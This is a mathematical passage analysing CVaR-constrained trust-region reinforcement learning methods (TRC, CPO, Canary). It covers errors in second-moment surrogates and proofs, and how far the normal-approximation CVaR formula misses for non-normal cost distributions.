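A CPO update with KL limit $\delta$ can exceed the cost limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.001$, this is $443\,\epsilon_C$. Even if the new policy's actions in the worst state are on average only 0.01 more costly than the old policy's, the bound allows an excess of 4.4, which is more than TRC's entire limit of 2.5. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties are steep when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and would force very small steps, so CPO leaves them out of the optimization and limits the KL divergence instead.

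### The second moment

Kim and Oh construct a surrogate of the same form for the second moment, using the squared-cost advantage $A_S$ and the doubly discounted state distribution $d_2^\pi$:

$$J_S^\pi(\pi')=J_S(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_2^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}A_S(s,a)\right].$$

Their Theorem 1 states that $J_S(\pi')$ exceeds this by at most $\frac{2\epsilon_S}{1-\gamma^2}\max_s D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]$, where

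$$\epsilon_S=\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\max_s\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_S(s,a)]+\frac{2\gamma\max_s V_C(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_2^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}[c].$$

The first part of $\epsilon_S$ vanishes as the policies converge, as in CPO, but the second part depends on the average cost of a step, which stays positive however small the update is. The whole penalty therefore shrinks only in proportion to the policy change. A surrogate with an error of that size can have the wrong gradient even at the current policy.

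It does have the wrong gradient, and the cause is the cross term $2\gamma c\,V_C(s')$ in the recursion for the second moment. A new policy changes the expected future cost $V_C$, but $A_S$ uses the old policy's $V_C$ throughout. The exact change in the second moment is

$$J_S(\pi')-J_S(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_2^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_S(s,a)+2\gamma c\left(V_C^{\pi'}(s')-V_C^{\pi}(s')\right)\right],$$

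and the surrogate leaves out the last term. Squaring a cost return multiplies each cost by every other cost in the episode. The surrogate accounts for what an action does to the square of the costs that follow it, but ignores the products of those costs with the ones the agent has already incurred.

The earlier example with a 1% chance of cost shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent now controls that chance: at each step it takes a risky action, which costs 1, with probability $p$, and otherwise a free one. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.015 gives a KL divergence of 0.00096, just inside a trust region of 0.001. With exact critics and unlimited data, the surrogates give these values:

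| | Current policy, p = 0.01 | Surrogate for p = 0.015 | True value at p = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| Second moment | 1.497 | 2.246 | 2.992 |
| Variance | 0.497 | −0.004 | 0.742 |

The true variance rises by half, while the surrogate variance falls below zero. They still move in opposite directions for smaller steps, because at $p=0.01$ the true variance increases at a rate of 49 per unit of $p$ and the surrogate variance decreases at a rate of 50.

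Theorem 1 still holds in this case, because its penalty of 1.86 exceeds the surrogate's shortfall of 0.75. But the published penalty can also be too small. If $p$ rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the second moment rises from 0.0602 to 0.1403. This increase of 0.0801 exceeds the theorem's upper bound of 0.0701. The mistake is in a lemma that bounds the change in $V_C$ using the largest value of $V_C(s)$, when the derivation needs the largest expected cost return after any single action. A policy that rarely takes the risky action has a low $V_C$, here 0.1, even though the expected cost return after that action is 1.099. Using the larger number in the lemma corrects that step.

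### From two moments to a bound on CVaR

Theorem 2 combines the two surrogates. Let $\hat\mu=J_C^\pi(\pi')$ be the surrogate mean and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation that the surrogates imply, so that $\hat\sigma^2=J_S^\pi(\pi')-\hat\mu^2$. Let $\sigma(\pi')$ be the new policy's true standard deviation and $D$ the largest total variation distance in any state. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_{\pi'})\le\hat\mu+k\hat\sigma+\left(\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2k\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{CVaR}}}{(1-\gamma^2)\,\sigma(\pi')}\right)D,$$

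where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{CVaR}}$ combines $\epsilon_S$ with an allowance for the error in the squared mean.

The first line of the proof sets $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_{\pi'})$ equal to the normal formula, and the rest of the proof concerns only $\mu+k\sigma$, not the actual tail. In the example of easy and hard layouts, the normal formula gave 10.5 and the true CVaR was about 14. Even a perfect version of Theorem 2 would guarantee only that the 10.5 does not rise much, leaving the true CVaR unconstrained. Shrinking the trust region does not reduce this shape error, because the error is present before the policy changes. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, present a later method that reuses TRC's surrogates and call the same expression a "mean-std constraint", which is a more accurate name for what the theorem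 controls.

The standard deviation in the denominator comes from the way the proof compares two square roots. It uses

$$\sqrt x-\sqrt y=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt x+\sqrt y}\le\frac{x-y}{\sqrt x}\qquad(x\ge y),$$

with the true variance as $x$ and the surrogate variance as $y$. As the new policy's variance approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the theorem is least informative about the policies with the most predictable costs. This is avoidable. Adding the allowance for error to the surrogate variance before taking the root gives a bound of the form $k\sqrt{y+\text{allowance}}$, which stays finite.

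The treatment of the squared mean has a gap too. Write $P=2\gamma\epsilon_C D/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the penalty on the mean. CPO's bound gives $J_C(\pi')\ge J_C^\pi(\pi')-P$. Kim and Oh square both sides to obtain

$$J_C^\pi(\pi')^2-J_C(\pi')^2\le 2P\,J_C^\pi(\pi')-P^2,$$

and justify this by the fact that costs are never negative. Squaring preserves the inequality only if $J_C^\pi(\pi')-P$ is itself nonnegative, which means that the surrogate mean must be at least as large as the penalty. If the surrogate mean is 1 and the penalty is 3, the printed inequality implies that the true mean is at least 2. But the only thing known is that it is at least −2.

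The condition holds in the example, where the surrogate mean is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.5, but it need not hold in general. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy distance of 0.02 and $\epsilon_C=0.02$, the penalty is 7.9, three times TRC's limit. Kim and Oh repaired this step in the proof for the off-policy version. Theorem 2 also omits the absolute value signs in CPO's definition of $\epsilon_C$. Without them, the penalty is negative whenever the new policy lowers expected cost in every state, and a worst-case allowance should never be negative.

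### Dropping the penalties

None of these penalties enters the calculation that TRC performs. Kim and Oh remove them, for the same reason as CPO, and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}A(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C^{\pi_k}(\pi)+k\sqrt{J_S^{\pi_k}(\pi)-J_C^{\pi_k}(\pi)^2}\le\frac{d}{1-\gamma},\quad \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\|\pi)[s]\right]\le\delta,$$

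where $A(s,a)$ is the reward advantage and $d$ is the per-step limit.

CPO can drop its penalty with only modest error because the surrogate for the mean is correct to first order. The surrogate for the second moment has a first-order error that the penalty accounted for, so dropping the penalty leaves that error in the constraint.

The KL limit doesn't fully replace the distance in the theorem either. TRC's penalty depends on the largest policy change in any state, whereas the trust region limits the average over visited states. If a state makes up a thousandth of all visits and the policy raises the probability of a risky action there from 25% to 75%, the KL divergence in that state is 0.55, but it adds only 0.00055 to the average. Achiam and colleagues derived their bound in terms of average distances so that a limit on average KL divergence would be enough, but Theorems 1 and 2 go back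 to using the maximum.

### The gradient of the constraint

The policy problem is not convex, so TRC replaces the CVaR constraint with its tangent at the current policy. Write $\mu=J_C$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{J_S-J_C^2}$. Differentiating the square root gives

$$\nabla\sigma=\frac{\nabla J_S-2\mu\nabla J_C}{2\sigma},$$

and therefore

$$\nabla(\mu+k\sigma)=\left(1-\frac{k\mu}{\sigma}\right)\nabla J_C+\frac{k}{2\sigma}\nabla J_S.$$

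For a mean of 1, a second moment of 5 and $\alpha=0.125$, the standard deviation is 2 and the gradient of the estimated CVaR is $0.176\,\nabla J_C+0.412\,\nabla J_S$. An update that raises the mean by 0.1 and the second moment by 0.5 raises the estimated CVaR by about 0.22. The weight on the mean is small because raising the mean while the second moment stays fixed reduces the variance. Once $\sigma$ falls below $k\mu$, the weight turns negative, and an optimizer can then lower the estimated CVaR by raising the mean cost at a fixed second moment.

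Both weights grow in proportion to $1/\sigma$ when the standard deviation is small. With the same mean and a second moment of 1.04, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the gradient becomes $-7.2\,\nabla J_C+4.1\,\nabla J_S$. This gradient is a small difference between two large terms estimated from noisy data, so modest errors in either term can change its direction.

### Solving for the step

TRC now solves the same simplified problem as CPO, except that the gradient $b$ and the excess $c$ come from the estimated CVaR instead of the mean cost. It maximizes $g^\top\Delta$ subject to $c+b^\top\Delta\le0$ and $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence.

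The trust region is an ellipsoid, and the safety constraint cuts it with a plane. A step within the ellipsoid can reduce the linearized CVaR by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^\top H^{-1}b}$. The update depends on how this maximum reduction compares with the current violation.

If the best step for reward, $\sqrt{2\delta/(g^\top H^{-1}g)}\,H^{-1}g$, also satisfies the safety constraint, the method takes it. If that step breaks the constraint but some other step inside the ellipsoid satisfies it, the solution lies where the plane meets the surface of the ellipsoid:

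$$\Delta=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b),\qquad \lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/w}{2\delta-c^2/w}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda c}{w},$$

with $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $w=b^\top H^{-1}b$. The term $-\nu b$ pulls the step away from higher CVaR, just far enough to meet the limit.

If no step in the trust region satisfies the constraint, TRC ignores reward and minimizes the estimated CVaR alone:

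$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

This happens routinely at the start of training, when a policy may be far above the limit. With several constraints, the recovery step is harder to choose because reducing one cost can raise another. Kim and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest step, measured by $H$, that reduces all the violated costs at once while keeping the other constraints satisfied. They prove that repeating this step reaches a safe policy in finite time if some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, the trust region is small enough and the constraints are convex in the policy's parameters. Neural network policies generally don't meet the convexity condition.

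Because the solution comes from an approximate problem, a careful implementation uses it only as a direction for the update. *SafeTAC*, by Kim, Heo and Oh, combines a trust region with the per-state CVaR constraint of WCSAC and uses a backtracking line search along that direction, shortening the step until it passes a set of checks. Oh describes TRC as also using a line search, although the original TRC paper does not mention one. A line search can detect errors caused by linearization, but not errors in the surrogates if it uses those surrogates to check the step.

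### What the missing term does to an update

The example with the risky action has a single parameter, $p$. At $p=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.125$, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 2.16, below a limit of 2.5. TRC's gradient has a slope of 41 per unit of $p$, so TRC estimates that raising $p$ to 0.015 will increase the CVaR to 2.37. The correct slope is 157, and the CVaR actually rises to 2.92. TRC therefore allows a step that takes the policy well over the limit.

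The recovery step does not reliably correct a bad step. At $p=0.015$, TRC's slope is still slightly positive, so the recovery step reduces $p$, but above about $p=0.0156$ the slope turns negative. A policy that starts training at $p=0.02$ has a mean cost return of 2 and a normal-formula CVaR of 3.63, so it needs a recovery step. The true slope there is 140, but TRC's is −25, so minimizing the estimated CVaR means taking the risky action more often.

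This failure requires a particular kind of cost. If costs are spread steadily over time, and incurring a cost does not much alter how later costs respond to the policy, the omitted part of $\nabla J_S$ is close to $\mu\nabla J_C$. TRC's CVaR gradient then falls short by roughly

$$\frac{k\mu}{2\sigma}\,\nabla J_C.$$

The shortfall is serious when the standard deviation is similar to the mean or smaller, as in the example, and mild when rare, high-cost episodes make the standard deviation much larger than the mean. For the final policies on TRC's simplest navigation task, the reported mean and CVaR of hazard entries imply a standard deviation nearly three times the mean. At that ratio the gradient loses about 0.3 of $\nabla J_C$, which is too little to reverse the gradient. This may be why TRC still met its limits there. The omission has no effect if an episode can contain at most one costly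 step, since there is then no earlier cost to multiply.

### Negative variances in code

TRC estimates the variance by subtracting one estimated quantity from another, so the result can be negative even though a true variance can't. The example shows that this can happen for a candidate policy even with perfect data. It can also happen for the current policy when the estimates are noisy or biased. In the example, it happens if the mean-cost critic predicts less than half the correct value while the estimate of $J_C$ is exact. A smaller error is enough when the cost return varies less.

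The TRC paper does not specify what to do when the quantity under the root is negative. In most numerical libraries, the square root of a negative number returns "not a number", and any comparison with that value is false. A line search that accepts a step only if the estimate is below the limit will therefore reject the step, while one that rejects a step only if the estimate is above the limit will accept it. If the code instead replaces the negative variance with zero, the estimated CVaR equals the mean. For the step to $p=0.015$, this gives an estimate of 1.5, but the correct CVaR is 2.92.

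Replacing a negative variance estimate with a tiny positive number also keeps the program running, but at the current policy it makes the factor $k/(2\sigma)$ enormous, and the next gradient may be mostly noise. Anyone adapting the code released by RLLAB, Kim and Oh's laboratory, should log how often the variance is negative before any correction. Frequent negative values indicate that the surrogate or the critics are unreliable, and a floor under the variance would hide this.

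### Reusing old data

TRC discards its data after each update, which is expensive on a real robot. The off-policy version by Kim and Oh draws on a replay buffer instead. Let $\mu$ now stand for the behaviour policy, meaning the mixture of old policies that produced the recorded actions. The off-policy surrogate for the mean is

$$J_C^{\mu,\pi}(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}A_C^\pi(s,a)\right],$$

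and the one for the second moment has the same form, with $A_S$ and doubly discounted states. The ratio corrects for the old policies' choice of actions, so the buffer has to store the probability with which the agent took each one. Nothing corrects for the old policies' choice of states.

The resulting error in the mean depends on two distances. The mismatch between the states in the buffer and those the new policy would visit grows with the distance between $\mu$ and $\pi'$. The average advantage of the new policy's actions grows with the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Kim and Oh's penalty contains the product of these distances. When the data come from the current policy, the two distances are equal and the penalty is quadratic in that distance, as in CPO. With old data, the first distance stays large even for a tiny update, so the penalty shrinks only in proportion to the second.

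A fixed trust region would therefore permit larger errors as the buffer grew more outdated. Off-policy TRC adjusts the region to compensate. It limits the product of the two distances and uses the triangle inequality to express this as a limit on the distance from the current policy alone. With $x=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi')}$ for the update and $h=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\|\pi)}$ for the age of the data, the requirement is $x(x+h)\le\delta$. Solving for $x$ gives

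$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi')\le\left(\sqrt{\delta+\tfrac14h^2}-\tfrac12h\right)^2.$$

For $\delta=0.001$, the permitted step shrinks quickly as the data become outdated:

| KL divergence between buffer and current policy | KL limit for the next update |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00038 |
| 0.01 | 0.000084 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000098 |

The gain from reusing data therefore depends on keeping the data in the buffer fairly recent. At a divergence of 0.1, the limit is about a hundredth of its on-policy value.

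The critics need a similar correction. A recorded trajectory shows what happened under an old policy, but the critics should predict costs under the current one. Off-policy TRC uses Retrace, an existing technique that builds each target from a sequence of temporal-difference errors, as GAE does, and also multiplies the later errors by

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\right)$$

for the actions along the way. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to take each of three successive actions, the errors that follow them count for an eighth of their usual weight. Capping the ratio at 1 stops a few unusual trajectories from dominating the target. The cost is that targets built from very old data depend mostly on the critic's own predictions. SafeTAC uses Retrace as well, with a target for the variance in place of the second moment.

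Each cycle of off-policy TRC runs the current policy, adds the new steps to the buffer, and estimates $J_C$ and $J_S$ from the new data only. It then samples trajectories from the buffer, computes Retrace targets and advantages, solves the policy problem with the adjusted KL limit, and trains the critics. Old data therefore affect the gradients, and so the direction of the update, but not the judgement of whether the current policy is safe.

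This version omits the same term, because the proof again ignores the change in $V_C$. Its penalty implies that both surrogates are exact when the data come from the new policy, since one of the two distances is then zero. This is correct for the mean but not for the second moment. In the example, data gathered at $p=0.015$ still give a second moment of 2.246, when the true value is 2.992. The adaptive limit reduces the absolute error by making each step smaller, but it doesn't remove the error as a share of the predicted change.

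### Adding past costs to the state

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids the problem by giving the critics the cost the agent has already incurred as an input. Its method, Canary, extends CPO to limit the probability that the cost return exceeds a threshold, using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. Canary's way of predicting the second moment would work equally well with the Gaussian formula.

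Let $y_t$ be the discounted cost accumulated before step $t$. The squared cost return is then

$$C_\pi^2=\sum_t\gamma^t\left(\gamma^tc_t^2+2y_tc_t\right).$$

Each product of two costs is now counted at the later step, when the earlier cost is already known. If the state includes $y_t$ and $\gamma^t$, the expression in brackets is an ordinary cost that depends only on the current step. The second moment is then the mean return of this cost, so CPO's surrogate and bound apply to it directly.

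In the risky-action example, this surrogate has the correct slope of 249 for the second moment, while TRC's has a slope of 150. At $p=0.015$ it predicts 2.74, and the true value is 2.99. Halving the step to $p=0.0125$ reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.06, the fourfold improvement that a trust-region method relies on. However, this surrogate requires a larger state and makes prediction harder, since the critic must learn how an action's value depends on past costs.

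Canary also removes the division by $\sigma$. In place of a constraint on the standard deviation, it requires

$$\left(\frac1\alpha-1\right)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\mu\le d,$$

where $\mu$ is again the mean cost return, $d$ is the limit on the cost return and $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. The gradient of the first condition is $(1/\alpha-1)\nabla J_S+2(d-\mu/\alpha)\nabla J_C$, which stays finite as the variance vanishes. TRC's constraint can take the same form, because $\mu+k\sigma\le d$ is equivalent to $k^2\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2$ together with $\mu\le d$. At $\alpha=0.125$ the multiplier on the variance would be $k^2=2.71$, in place of Cantelli's 7.

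The separate condition on the mean is needed because a policy whose mean lies far above the limit also makes $(d-\mu)^2$ large, so it could satisfy the squared inequality while being very unsafe. Canary's recovery rule therefore gives the mean priority. If no step in the trust region can bring the predicted mean below the limit, the method minimizes the mean alone. If a step can meet the limit on the mean but not the tail condition as well, the method minimizes the violation of the tail condition while keeping the mean within its limit. It optimizes reward only when a step can satisfy both conditions.

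Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound on how far an ordinary update can violate the two conditions. The bound assumes exact advantages and moments, and it does not cover violations of the tail condition after a recovery step. Like CPO's bound, it contains the factor $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their training experiments use undiscounted costs ($\gamma=1$), so the theorem gives no finite guarantee for the policies they trained.

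## How far the formula misses when costs are not normal

If the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost return are known exactly, the only remaining error comes from assuming that its distribution is normal. The formula can then overestimate or underestimate the CVaR. Underestimating is the dangerous error, but its size is bounded because the mean and variance limit how large the CVaR can be.

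### The worst tail that a mean and variance allow

Divide the episodes into the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the rest, breaking ties at random so that the tail has exactly the right size. Let $T$ be the average cost in the tail, which is the CVaR, and let $B$ be the average of the rest. Together they must give the overall mean:

$$\alpha T+(1-\alpha)B=\mu.$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of the cost is at least the variance between the two group averages:

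$$\sigma^2\ge\alpha(T-\mu)^2+(1-\alpha)(B-\mu)^2.$$

The first equation gives $B-\mu=-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(T-\mu)$. Substituting this into the second leaves $\sigma^2\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(T-\mu)^2$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\mu+R\sigma,\qquad R=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ the multiplier $R$ is exactly 3, and the normal factor is 1.755.

The two sides are equal when costs do not vary within either group, so the worst case is a cost with only two values. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives these values. The cost is $\mu+R\sigma$ with probability equal to the tail fraction $\alpha$, and $\mu-\sigma/R$ otherwise. At $\alpha=0.1$, one episode in ten has a cost three standard deviations above the mean, and the other nine have a cost a third of a standard deviation below it.

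The bound comes from finance, where an investor may know the mean and variance of a portfolio's losses but not their distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, traces the corresponding bound for value at risk to work published between 2001 and 2003. It credits Zymler and colleagues with discovering in 2013 that value at risk and CVaR have the same worst case. This is why $R^2$ also appears in Canary's condition, although Canary limits a probability rather than a CVaR.

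A small batch of episodes can't show the worst case. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives a smaller multiplier for $n$ equally likely outcomes, which reduces to $\sqrt{n-1}$ when the tail holds less than one outcome. A batch of 5,000 steps contains five full episodes of 1,000 steps, so the worst of them lies at most two standard deviations above the batch average. A policy with the worst possible tail at $\alpha=0.1$ would therefore look milder than it is in every such batch.

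### What the normal formula does guarantee

*Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (2016) shows that the worst case of a whole family of risk measures takes the form of a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Each member of the family therefore corresponds to a worst-case CVaR at some tail fraction. The normal formula has this form too. Setting $k=\sqrt{(1-\alpha')/\alpha'}$ and solving gives

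$$\alpha'=\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

The normal formula at tail fraction $\alpha$ is thus an upper bound on the CVaR at the larger tail fraction $\alpha'$ for any cost distribution. TRC sets $\alpha=0.125$, which gives $\alpha'\approx0.27$. If the moments are exact and $\mu+k\sigma$ is within the limit, the average cost of the worst 27% of episodes is also within the limit.

The chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 27%, about twice the 12.5% that a limit on the true CVaR would guarantee.

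### Costs that can't be negative

Safety costs are never negative, so $B\ge0$, and the equation for the mean gives a second limit:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\frac{\mu}{\alpha}.$$

In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) use this cap to show how little a limit on mean cost constrains CVaR. A policy with a mean cost of 25 can have a CVaR of 250 at $\alpha=0.1$ when all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes.

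The two limits together determine the largest possible understatement. Write $v=\sigma/\mu$ for the standard deviation relative to the mean. The ratio of the true CVaR to the reported one is at most

$$\frac{\min(1+Rv,\;1/\alpha)}{1+kv}.$$

As $v$ rises, this ratio grows while the first limit applies and shrinks once the second takes over. The switch happens at $v=R$, where the ratio peaks at

$$\frac{1/\alpha}{1+kR}.$$

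At $\alpha=0.1$, the true CVaR can be up to $10/6.27=1.60$ times the reported value, so the formula underestimates it by at most 37%.

| Tail fraction α | Normal factor k | Largest possible multiplier R | Largest ratio of true to reported CVaR | Largest understatement | Tail fraction that the formula covers for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.647 | 2.646 | 1.49 | 33% | 27% |
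| 0.1 | 1.755 | 3.000 | 1.60 | 37% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 2.063 | 4.359 | 2.00 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 9.950 | 3.63 | 72% | 12% |

The normal assumption matters much more for small tail fractions. As $\alpha$ shrinks, $R$ grows roughly like $1/\sqrt\alpha$, while $k$ grows only like the square root of a logarithm. If the cost distribution is unknown, a formula set to protect against the worst 1% of episodes is guaranteed to cover only the worst 12%.

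By contrast, there is no limit to the factor by which the formula can overstate CVaR, because the true CVaR can be arbitrarily close to the mean even when the standard deviation is large. Suppose one episode in 10,000 costs 101 and the others cost 0.99. The mean and standard deviation are both about 1, so the formula gives 2.76 at $\alpha=0.1$. The true CVaR is only 1.09, because the expensive episodes make up just a thousandth of the tail. For a given $v$, the reported value can be almost $1+kv$ times the true one, and $v$ can be arbitrarily large.

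The cap also shows that some of the formula's values are too high. No nonnegative cost can have a CVaR above $\mu/\alpha$, but at $\alpha=0.1$ the formula exceeds this limit whenever the standard deviation is more than 5.1 times the mean. An implementation could use $\mu/\alpha$ instead in these cases without losing any safety, if its estimate of the mean is correct.

### Costs that are mostly zero

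Many safety tasks have a cost that is zero in most episodes and large in a few. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within their budget of 25, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 100. They use the example to criticize limits on the mean, but it is also the exact worst case for the normal formula. The standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives $10+1.755\times30=62.7$, which underestimates the CVaR by 37%.

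If only one episode in 100 has a cost of 100 and the rest have zero cost, the error changes sign. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 9.95, so the formula gives 18.5. The true CVaR is 10, because one in ten of the worst tenth of episodes has a cost of 100 and the others have zero cost.

In general, let the costly outcome have probability $p$ and exceed the cheap one by $D$. The standard deviation is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If $p\le\alpha$, the whole costly group fits inside the tail and the CVaR lies $pD(1/\alpha-1)$ above the mean. If $p\ge\alpha$, the tail consists entirely of costly episodes and the CVaR lies $(1-p)D$ above the mean. Comparing each expression with $k\sigma$ shows that the formula understates the CVaR only when

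$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+(1/\alpha-1)^2}<p<\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ this interval runs from about 3.7% to 24.5%. It does not depend on the size of either cost, although the percentage error does. For costs of 0 and 100, the formula compares with the truth as follows:

| Share of episodes that cost 100 | Normal formula at α = 0.1 | True CVaR | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.6 | 1 | 5.6 times the true value |
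| 1% | 18.5 | 10 | +85% |
| 5% | 43.2 | 50 | −14% |
| 10% | 62.7 | 100 | −37% |
| 20% | 90.2 | 100 | −10% |
| 30% | 110.4 | 100 | +10% |
| 50% | 137.7 | 100 | +38% |

In the last two rows, the formula returns a CVaR above the highest possible cost. The real cost never exceeds 100, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a tail beyond that.

The interval depends on $\alpha$. It runs from 5.2% to 27% at TRC's setting of 0.125, and from 0.07% to 12.3% at $\alpha=0.01$. The formula can therefore overstate a policy's risk at one tail fraction and understate it at another. When 1% of episodes cost 100, the formula overstates the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ by 85%, but at $\alpha=0.01$ it gives 27.5 when the true value is 100.

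Training can move a policy across the whole interval. Suppose every collision in Kim and Oh's wheeled-robot simulation has the same cost and nothing else has a cost. At $\alpha=0.125$, the formula then overstates the CVaR by 21% when the robot collides in 40% of episodes, and understates it by 26% when the rate falls to 10%. At 1%, it gives more than twice the true value.

### Two clusters of cost

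Costs that form two clusters behave much like two-valued costs if the clusters are narrow and far apart. In the earlier example of easy and hard layouts, with mean costs of 4 and 14, the formula understated the CVaR by a quarter. One layout in ten was hard, the share at which the formula does worst on two-valued costs. If half of all layouts are hard, the formula gives 17.9 and the true CVaR is 15.4, so the formula errs in the safe direction by overstating the CVaR.

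When costs vary within each cluster, the formula understates CVaR over a wider range of hard-layout shares. In this example, that range is about 0.6% to 29%, compared with 3.7% to 24.5% if costs took only two values. The errors in the added parts of the range are small. With 2% hard layouts, the formula gives 7.2 and the true CVaR is 7.5.

Yang and colleagues built a toy environment, SpyGame, to compare a normal cost distribution with a bimodal one. An agency sends a spy on up to 100 missions, and the spy chooses a risk level $a$ between 0 and 1 for each. The cost of a mission represents the traces the spy leaves behind and is uniform between $0.5a$ and $1.5a$. The reward is uniform between $a-0.25$ and $0.75+a+0.5a^2$. In the first version, every spy completes all 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent terms and is close to normal. In the second version, the game ends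 after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Spies who fail this test have a very low total cost, which creates a second cluster.

WCSAC with a normal safety critic met its limit in the first version, but in the second, training with $\alpha=0.1$ left the CVaR above the limit. Yang and colleagues explain that a normal approximation can underestimate the CVaR of a bimodal cost. They illustrate this with a skewed distribution whose fitted normal curve has the correct mean and standard deviation but too thin a tail.

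Shape error has the wrong sign to explain this result, at least for a spy who takes the same risk on every mission. If $a=0.1$, about 6% of spies fail the test and cost around 0.5 each, while the other 94% cost around 10. The mean is 9.4 and the standard deviation is 2.3, so the normal formula gives 13.4, well above the true CVaR of 10.5, and a normal critic with exact moments should have been too cautious. Other choices of $a$ do not reverse this, because even at $a=0$ only 22.5% of spies fail, so the high cost is still the more common one.

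A moment error is a better candidate, because WCSAC's square-root loss makes the learned variance too small. If the estimated standard deviation shrinks to zero, the formula returns the mean of 9.4, which is below the true CVaR. A trained policy may also vary its risk from mission to mission, which would change the shape of the distribution. Two peaks in a histogram are not enough to show that the normal formula understates the tail, because that depends more on the share of episodes in the costly peak than on the number of peaks.

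### Skewed costs

Suppose a robot gets stuck in a hazard and has the same small chance of escaping at every step. The time it spends there, and hence its cost, is then approximately exponential. An exponential cost with mean 1 also has standard deviation 1. It exceeds the level $\log(1/\alpha)$ with probability $\alpha$, and beyond any level the expected further cost is again 1, because the time already spent does not affect the chance of escape. The true CVaR is therefore

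$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=1+\log(1/\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ the true value is 3.30 and the normal formula gives 2.76, which is 17% too low. At $\alpha=0.01$ the true value is 5.61 and the formula gives 3.67, which is 35% too low. For tail fractions above about 0.34 the formula's value is too high, because a tail that broad includes many moderate costs, which are lower here than they would be for a normal variable.

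The practical effect at $\alpha=0.1$ is moderate. If a policy's reported CVaR equals the limit, an exponential cost exceeds the limit in 6.4% of episodes, compared with 4.0% for a normal cost.

### Heavy-tailed costs

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls off more slowly than exponentially. The Pareto distribution is the standard example. With minimum 1 and index $b$, the probability that the cost exceeds $x$ is $x^{-b}$, so at $b=3$ a cost ten times as high is a thousand times less likely to be exceeded. The CVaR for $b>1$ is

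$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{b}{b-1}\,\alpha^{-1/b}.$$

A Pareto distribution with index 3 has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87. At $\alpha=0.1$ the true CVaR is 3.23 and the formula gives 3.02, which is less than 7% too low. This error is smaller than for the exponential distribution, even though the Pareto tail is much heavier, because rare extreme costs raise the standard deviation and therefore the formula's CVaR. At $\alpha=0.01$ the larger standard deviation is not enough to make up for the heavy tail, and the formula gives 3.81 when the true value is 6.96, which is 45% too low.

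A heavier tail can even make the formula overestimate the CVaR. At index 2.1 the standard deviation rises to 4.2, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the formula gives 9.2 when the true CVaR is 5.7. At index 2 and below, the variance is infinite, so the formula gives no finite estimate, although the CVaR is finite for any index above 1.

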